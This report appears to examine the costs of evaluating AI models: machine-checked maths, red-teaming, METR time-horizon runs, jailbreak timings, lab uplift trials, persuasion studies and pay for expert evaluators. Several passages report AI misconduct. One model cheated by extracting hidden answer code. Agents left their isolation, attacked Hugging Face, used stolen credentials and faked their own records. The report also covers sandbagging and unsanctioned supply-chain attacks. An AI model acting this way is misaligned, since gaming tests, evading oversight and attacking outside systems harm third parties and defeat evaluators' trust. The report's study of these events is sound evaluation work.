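Even a formally verified result can take a lot of effort to use. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Bloom put more effort than most into understanding Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1. He recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and wrote a detailed sketch for his website. He and Adamczewski still describe the five Astra solutions as not properly "digested", although Lean has confirmed every step. Deciding whether a proof contains a new idea or a clever arrangement of old ones requires the same scarce experts as refereeing.

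### The drift towards what is cheap to check

Because machine checking is so much cheaper, evaluators may learn a lot about AI in mathematics and programming but little about it elsewhere. Grading one model on GDPval would cost about $99,000, by the estimate given earlier. Epoch AI could run four models through FrontierMath Erdős for less, at $20,400 each, without recruiting any graders. A new model can therefore have scores on machine-checkable tests within days, while its scores on office work or business decisions come late or not at all.

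Training may widen the gap, because AI companies improve reasoning models by rewarding good answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Models may then improve fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks can score cheaply. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility for Open Problems, which favours questions that ask for a concrete object or algorithm. Open Problems also leans towards combinatorics and number theory, so it is not a representative sample even of mathematics.

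Even in mathematics, a purely automated score misses some faults. First Proof's reviewers found poor citations in most of GPT-6 Astra's October solutions, and Lean would not have detected them. In software, MirrorCode supplies the original program as a complete specification of what the agent should build. Few clients can describe what they want that precisely, and working out what they want is often much of a programmer's job.

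The rising cost of expert evaluation is less worrying in mathematics than in most fields, because programs can check a growing range of mathematical work. As AI systems get better at formalisation, proof assistants can check more research proofs, and referees can spend their time judging whether the results are interesting. Programs can't do the same for law or medicine, since nobody knows how to write down "good advice" as a statement that a program could verify. A rising score on FrontierMath Erdős is good evidence that models are getting better at proving theorems but weak evidence that their legal advice is improving, so evaluators still have to pay lawyers to read that advice.

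## Red-teaming and reading through what agents did

A program can confirm that an attack on a model's safeguards worked, but not that every other attack would fail. Red-teaming therefore has no natural end, and its cost depends on how long skilled people keep looking for attacks. Funders pay for those people's hours and for a written judgment of what the results mean. The testers also need more access to the model than a customer gets, and sometimes a secure place to run it.

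METR (2026) describes one such arrangement for its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on private information.

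### What finding nothing is worth

Testers who report no weakness may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all. Suppose they have the same chance of finding a weakness in every hour and would need *T* hours on average. The probability that they find nothing in *h* hours is then exp(−*h*/*T*). If a weakness takes seven hours to find on average, testers will miss it 87 percent of the time if they stop after one hour and 5 percent of the time if they continue for 21 hours.

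To rule out an average of *T* hours or less to break a safeguard with 95 percent confidence, testers have to search for about three times *T* without success. Forty hours without success rule out averages below about 13 hours. Showing that a safeguard takes more than 100 hours to break on average requires 300 hours, which would cost $15,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour for programmers. The calculation assumes a constant chance of success, but testers try known attacks first, so the chance changes over time. It also covers only attackers who resemble the testers, and an outsider may think of an attack that they didn't.

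### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak". This is an attack that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using an already public attack. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

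Xander Davies of AISI gives further timings in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), and The Decoder reports one for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later model, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two types of request | Biological | About 5 hours |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
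| Recent models from two companies | Biological | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

These figures are too few and too varied to show a trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours above are for different kinds of misuse, and Davies calls time a rough measure. AISI's testers have also improved their methods, so the 40-fold increase between the first two models probably understates how much stronger the safeguards became.

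The labour for a successful attack is still cheap, though at $50 an hour its cost rose from about $8 to $350. AISI's experts work this fast only because attacking models is their regular job, and the timings leave out the cost of employing them between tests. The timings also cover only successful searches. When testers can't break a safeguard, the cost depends on how long they try before giving up.

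FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures an attacker's costs in dollars instead. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each. It did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows only that they withstood the amount of effort FAR.AI put into attacking them.

Developers can also buy search time through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Bounties pay only for successes, so most of the work isn't reflected in the payout, as with the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose 100 people each search for 20 hours and one wins $20,000. The developer gets 2,000 hours of searching for $10 an hour. If nobody wins, the developer pays no prize, but the result is hard to interpret unless the participants recorded their hours.

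### Better safeguards or more capable models

Attacks could be taking longer because developers have built better safeguards or because more capable models are harder to fool. AISI's evidence suggests that it is mainly the safeguards. In one of Davies's comparisons, the same model took five hours to break on biological requests and ten minutes on others. The model's general capability was the same in both tests, so the difference must come largely from the extra protection its developer gave to biology. Some of it may come from the subject itself, since AISI notes that safeguards are easier to build where few legitimate requests resemble the harmful ones.

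AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Comparing successive models from one company is less conclusive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. If the remaining requests succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra, compared with 2.4 for Sol. But Astra is also more capable, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the training techniques and how much from greater capability.

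Capability raises the cost of testing in other ways. A more capable model can do more dangerous things, so testers have more to look for. It can also work for longer without help, so testers have more to read.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR launches about 1,000 runs, six for each task. Programs score the runs, but people have to check whether the model cheated. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then examine those runs and decide their scores. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not say how many people reviewed the runs of GPT-5.6 Sol or how many hours they spent.

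METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
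| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may make the estimate too low. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for defeating the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a strong model.

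Paying for more runs of the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR could close the loopholes and test the model again, but someone would have to find and fix each one. The wording of the instructions also needs attention, because METR suspects it affects how often models cheat.

METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion still depended on expert judgment, even after 1,000 runs had been completed and reviewed.

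### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to share a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

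The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, which is at most 18 person-days, or 144 hours at eight hours a day. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

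Reading the messages alone would have taken 175 hours at ten seconds each. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work and would cost $3.25 million at $50 an hour.

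Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read themselves. The agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, while 144 hours of the investigators' time would cost $7,200 at the same $50 hourly rate. Sol's cyber safeguards initially interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI had to switch them off for the investigators.

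The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Their reports were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could but had to trust much of the rest. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes.

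Other errors were subtler. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description to a private project. The AI's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested the first account might have been too harsh.

Sol was also an awkward choice of assistant because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately faked, and an automated search for these missed several cases.

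The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but without the AI they could not have covered this much material in the time they had. Their counts of agents and messages are more reliable than their accounts of what the agents intended, since anyone with the data could repeat the counts. Even this investigation did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry of that kind could take weeks or months.

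### Making a test look real

Many of the ExploitGym agents tried to work out how the scorer would judge them, and some researched ways to fake their own records. This is a problem for behavioural testing, because a model that recognises a test may not act as it would in ordinary use. It might also hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging and found no models reasoning about doing it. In a few cases, models noticed they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The failure to detect sandbagging is only mildly reassuring, because AISI found that such monitors become less accurate on harder tasks, where deliberate failures are difficult to distinguish from honest mistakes.

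METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which.

A more convincing setting takes more work to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a research company's computer network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and an AI model solved it the first time AISI used it. One person working full time for five months at $50 an hour would cost about $40,000. The real figure must be higher, because an American security company helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review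 it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Running the test was cheap by comparison, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test showed a large improvement. But success rates can't distinguish the two newer models, and testing a stronger successor would require a harder network.

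Zero Energy also lacked much of what a real company has, including staff working and a security team watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Adding people would make the test more realistic but also much more expensive. Four defenders on duty throughout a median GPT-6 Astra run of 42.6 hours would work a total of 170 hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $8,500, or 20 times the cost of running the model.

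A realistic test can also be dangerous if the model has a route to real systems, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. When AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task, it had other language models simulate the whole setting, so no real organisation could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more such attacks than by earlier OpenAI models. Simulation avoids months of building a test environment, but it may contain inconsistencies that a capable model can spot. Someone has to read the transcripts to judge whether the model believed the setting was real.

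### The time before a release

Outside testers have to fit this work around a developer's release schedule. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, followed on 9 July. METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so the 13 days between the two publications might not have been long enough to run another.

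Short deadlines limit what testers can learn from finding nothing. If one specialist searches a model's safeguards for two working weeks (80 hours) and finds no flaw, they can rule out only that the average time needed to find one is below about 27 hours. Five specialists who each searched for two weeks and found nothing could raise that limit to about 133 hours, but few organisations have five such people free at short notice.

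Developers can automate more of the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 automatically. If a GPU hour costs $1, 700,000 of them cost as much as 14,000 hours of a specialist's time at $50 an hour. OpenAI also used expert testers from inside and outside the company, but the system card's summary doesn't give their total hours, so readers can't compare the two efforts.

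The safeguards may also change after the testers have finished. After AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI made several updates, and The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version. Checking it properly would have required another search, which would probably have taken longer than six hours if the updates had worked.

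## Uplift studies with human participants

An uplift study tests whether a model's advice helps people carry out a task, whereas getting past the model's safeguards shows only that an attacker can obtain forbidden advice. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and give them a task with a measurable outcome. Assessors score the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so researchers can attribute to the AI any difference too large to be chance. The control group usually has internet access, because the study is meant to measure what AI adds to what people can already look up.

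A model's own test score can't replace a study with human participants. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took. Novices with AI help scored 28 percent in a study by Scale AI's research division, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. Those models may be stronger than the ones the novices used, which would explain part of the gap. But novices also ask the wrong questions and can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. In a laboratory, they would also have to carry out the advice themselves.

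### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For the control group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

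The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

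Participants inevitably knew whether they had access to AI. To keep the assessors from knowing, two couriers collected the samples, and the two groups' samples were mixed before anyone measured them against fixed thresholds.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

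| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this is weak evidence. Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

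Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success as well as more than a doubling. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent.

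AI seems to have helped people get started. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step, except the last one in DNA assembly. In that task, the AI users requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

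METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, estimates the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It took a team of four more than a year. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, so the trial cost about $84 per participant-hour, including staff and laboratory costs. METR considers the total comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, estimating $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, evaluators would need to recruit new novices to repeat the trial, while they can reuse a benchmark on newer models.

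### How many people a trial needs

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The standard formula for comparing two success rates shows how large a trial has to be:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent. Setting z₂ to 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, to 80 percent.

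Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without AI and 10 percent succeed with it. The term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 430 people per group. A study needs far fewer people to detect a larger effect.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 11% | About 650 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
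| 6.6% | 21.6% | About 80 |
| 5% | 25% | About 46 |

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6 percent of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a success rate of about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 percent.

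The result makes a large benefit from AI unlikely but doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 percent.

Distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent would take about 860 participants in total. At $12,400 each, that would cost $10.7 million. This estimate is probably too high, because METR says most of the trial's costs were fixed. But a laboratory that can take 153 people at a time would need six eight-week rounds, or nearly a year, and the models would change in the meantime.

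A smaller trial may still be enough for safety decisions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how a future trial would affect their estimate of the risk of a large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 0.7 percent if they assumed that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. A trial of 153 people is large enough to detect that difference in success rates, but it would probably miss the gradual improvement that the forecasters mostly expect. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7 percent if researchers repeat the trial in 2026 and 11 percent if they repeat it in 2030.

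### Whether written tests predict laboratory results

Most public uplift studies in biology involve no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite examples from OpenAI and RAND, a research institute, in which participants planned procedures or looked for information. The Scale AI study gave novices up to 13 hours to work through eight sets of computer-based problems, using either several AI models or the internet alone. Studies like this need no cell cultures or safety officers, and researchers can score many of the answers against a key.

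The models in the Scale AI study included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's laboratory trial. Novices with these models scored above the experts' average on Scale AI's written tests, but in the laboratory, novices with the same models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without them. The comparison is rough because the participants, tasks and scoring all differed, but anyone relying on the written scores would have expected a larger benefit than the laboratory trial found.

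Specialists made the same mistake. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the beginners in the control group and 27 percent of those in the AI group to complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists in the sample were further off despite their expertise, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8 and 16 percent.

A lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice, doesn't seem to fully explain the result. More than half of the control group grew cells, which requires sterile technique and a trained eye, while fewer than a fifth of either group completed the DNA assembly, which requires more planning. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. They also report that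 models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a written test could have revealed this by asking a model to plan a whole procedure instead of answering separate questions. Such a test would still miss mistakes in laboratory technique. For now, written studies can help spot a possible danger early, but they can't show how large it is. Calibrating them would take several laboratory trials, and only one large trial has been done.

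*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a test protocol with volunteers, that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. It favors detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. These can explain why AI helped or failed, as the transcripts did for Active Site, and they require far fewer participants. But a company deciding how strong its safeguards must be also needs to know roughly how much the AI helps, and a handful of volunteers is too few to estimate that.

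Small studies should at least disclose this limitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for safety reports, recommends stating what an uplift experiment has enough statistical power to show. It also warns that control participants may use AI after hours, learn from people who have it, or come across it in ordinary web searches. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but keeping a control group free of AI will become harder as daily use becomes more common.

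### Programmers who won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's first trial with programmers, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Because every developer worked under both conditions, METR needed far fewer people than it would have for two separate groups. Measuring completion time instead of success or failure also gave it more information from each task.

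The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Fortune reports that the result surprised both the researchers and the developers. People can evidently be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, so a survey is a poor substitute for a trial. Still, the trial included only 16 people, who used the tools of early 2025 on code they knew well.

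METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

The people who refuse to take part are likely to be those who gain most from AI, so losing them makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI saves 60 developers 10 percent of their time and another 40 developers 50 percent. The average saving is 26 percent. If 30 of the 40 who benefit most refuse, the average among the remaining 70 is about 16 percent. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

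METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts claiming that the new study found an 18 percent gain.

METR could pay people more to work without AI, but the developers who gain most from it would ask for the most money. Even if they agreed, someone who had relied on AI for a year might have become slower without it. The trial would then measure the effect of taking AI away, rather than how much it adds to the work of a programmer who doesn't depend on it.

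### Champion debaters and canvassers

Evaluators of AI persuasion needed experts as the comparison group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched members of the public with an AI or human persuader for a text conversation, usually about a British political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. The study compares AI with people instead of measuring how much AI helps them, but it uses random assignment, as uplift studies do.

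An AI that beats ordinary people might still lose to a professional, so Hackenburg and colleagues recruited increasingly skilled opponents.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

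Finding and preparing these opponents took a lot of work. The tournament involved 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations, only to pick the 87 best. At 14 minutes each, the conversations took about 2,200 hours before the main study began. The debaters, who included four world champions, each spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Afterward, the AI still led by 4.1 points, and the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

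The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour, almost 12 times the rate for the randomly chosen persuaders. In a separate experiment, they and the AI tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These studies could detect small differences because they collected 18,978 short conversations. They measured persuasion in text between strangers, so an experienced salesperson meeting someone face to face might do better. The AI's advantage depended heavily on speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

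Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. How long the effect lasts matters for judging the danger of AI persuasion, but researchers can only measure it by waiting.

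### Results about last year's models

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available around the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the laboratory four days before the trial ended. By the time the results were published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was more than three times GPT-5's.

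| Study | Data collection | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| METR's second developer trial | From August 2025 | February 2026, without a reliable estimate |
| Persuasion experiments | October 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 |

Faster writing would help, and the other two completed studies were published only about a month after data collection ended. But even if Active Site had published the day after its trial ended, the result would have described models chosen in June. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR, so an eight-week trial can't inform the decision to release.

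METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. At $1.9 million each, the trials would cost about $317,000 a month, although later ones should be cheaper because the methods already exist. This schedule works only if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies and remove the safeguards, and the company can't secure those copies if a trial finds a danger six months later.

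METR also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. This would keep the results current but leave fewer participants for each model. Splitting 153 people among a control group and two models puts 51 in each group. If 6.6 percent of the control group succeeded, the trial would have 80 percent power only if a model raised that rate to about 26 percent. A trial with two groups would need a rise to about 22 percent.

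Researchers can use fewer participants by measuring progress through a task's steps instead of whether people finish it. More people reach the early steps, so differences between groups are easier to detect. But early progress can be misleading. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group did better at every step except the last, and slightly fewer of its members succeeded than in the control group. Counting only the earlier steps would have made AI appear helpful for that task.

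Evaluators could also reuse the transcripts by giving a new model the questions that participants asked in 2025 and having biologists check its advice, which would take days instead of months. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice has improved, which is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result when judging newer models. But the improvement doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since they might misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly. They would also ask a better model different questions from those in the transcripts.

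Benchmarks are faster still. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that test whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI can run them on every new model before release, but no novices take part, so the tasks can't measure uplift.

A sensible compromise is to use benchmarks and transcripts to decide when a new laboratory trial is most urgent. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because developing them takes months. This makes a late result less dangerous, though companies may spend money on safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

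Trials with experts will be harder to run than any of these. METR wants to know whether AI helps skilled teams design new biological or chemical threats, and it expects these teams to be harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define when nobody has done the task before. Active Site could advertise for beginners at local universities and on social media, but few specialists could leave their jobs for eight weeks. Those who could might refuse to work without AI, as METR's programmers did.

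## The supply, pay and funding of qualified evaluators

Few specialists can leave their jobs for eight weeks, but many will write questions or grade answers in their spare time if the pay is good enough. AI companies also hire specialists for their spare hours, mostly to train models. Evaluators therefore compete for specialists' time with the companies they evaluate, which are its biggest buyers.

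### A model of scarce judgment

*The Benchmark Ceiling* gives a formal account of why good tests become more expensive. It treats a benchmark score as a noisy public signal of a model's true quality. The signal becomes noisier as the benchmark loses validity, which happens when models improve, questions leak into training data, or developers tune models to the test.

The useful signal comes from the hardest questions that models can still sometimes answer. The paper builds on item response theory, the statistical theory of test questions. In its simplest version, a question that a model answers correctly with probability *p* provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This value is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.01 when *p* is 99 percent, so one question of the first kind provides as much information as about 25 of the second. Questions that every model or no model can answer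 provide no information.

In the paper, C(θ) is the cost of producing a question of difficulty θ. If frontier models have capability *c*, replacing worn-out questions costs about C(*c*). The paper assumes that C is convex, meaning that each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. The conclusion that replacement costs rise convexly with capability depends entirely on that assumption.

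A benchmark's validity *B* changes over time as follows:

B(next period) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

Here δ is the share of validity lost in each period and *A* is the amount that new work restores. The paper assumes that δ rises with capability and leaks, and that *A* rises with investment, access to elite evaluators and accountability. Keeping *B* at 1 requires *A* to equal δ. If δ rose from 20 to 50 percent, the benchmark would need two and a half times as much renewal, even if each question cost the same.

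In this model, private producers invest too little because they capture only part of a benchmark's benefits. The paper assumes their share, α, is below one, and regulators, customers and rival developers get the rest. If an improvement costs $1 million and is worth $3 million in total, a producer who captures a fifth of that gets back $600,000 and doesn't make the improvement. This is standard public-goods economics, and it probably describes commercial producers well, but a nonprofit such as METR is limited more by what its funders will give.

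*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that organisers keep live questions secret but publish how they choose questions and evaluators. This recommendation looks weaker after FrontierMath, where errors in the answer key went uncorrected for a long time. Secrecy limits leaks, but the equation for validity has no term for such errors.

### The evidence from micro1

The paper also includes pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points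 higher than the easiest.

Mark Esposito, who wrote the paper with Liu Zhang of Harvard University, is micro1's chief economist. The company sells expert labour, so it benefits if readers conclude that such labour is scarce and underpaid. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will keep needing human judgment as it improves. Its co-author Ali Ansari is micro1's founder and chief executive. The pay figures may still be right, but they come from an unpublished manuscript, so outsiders can't easily check them.

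Even taken at face value, the data are weak evidence for convex costs. People who earn more in their main jobs than micro1 offers have little reason to sign up, which would produce a positive average premium even without any scarcity. The gap between hard and easy tasks is better evidence, but it compares tasks with one another, so it can't show that pay rises as models improve. The gap is also fairly small, at 28 points, or $28 an hour for someone who earns $100 an hour in their main job. The hours needed for a human baseline, by contrast, double whenever the task length doubles.

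### What specialists earn

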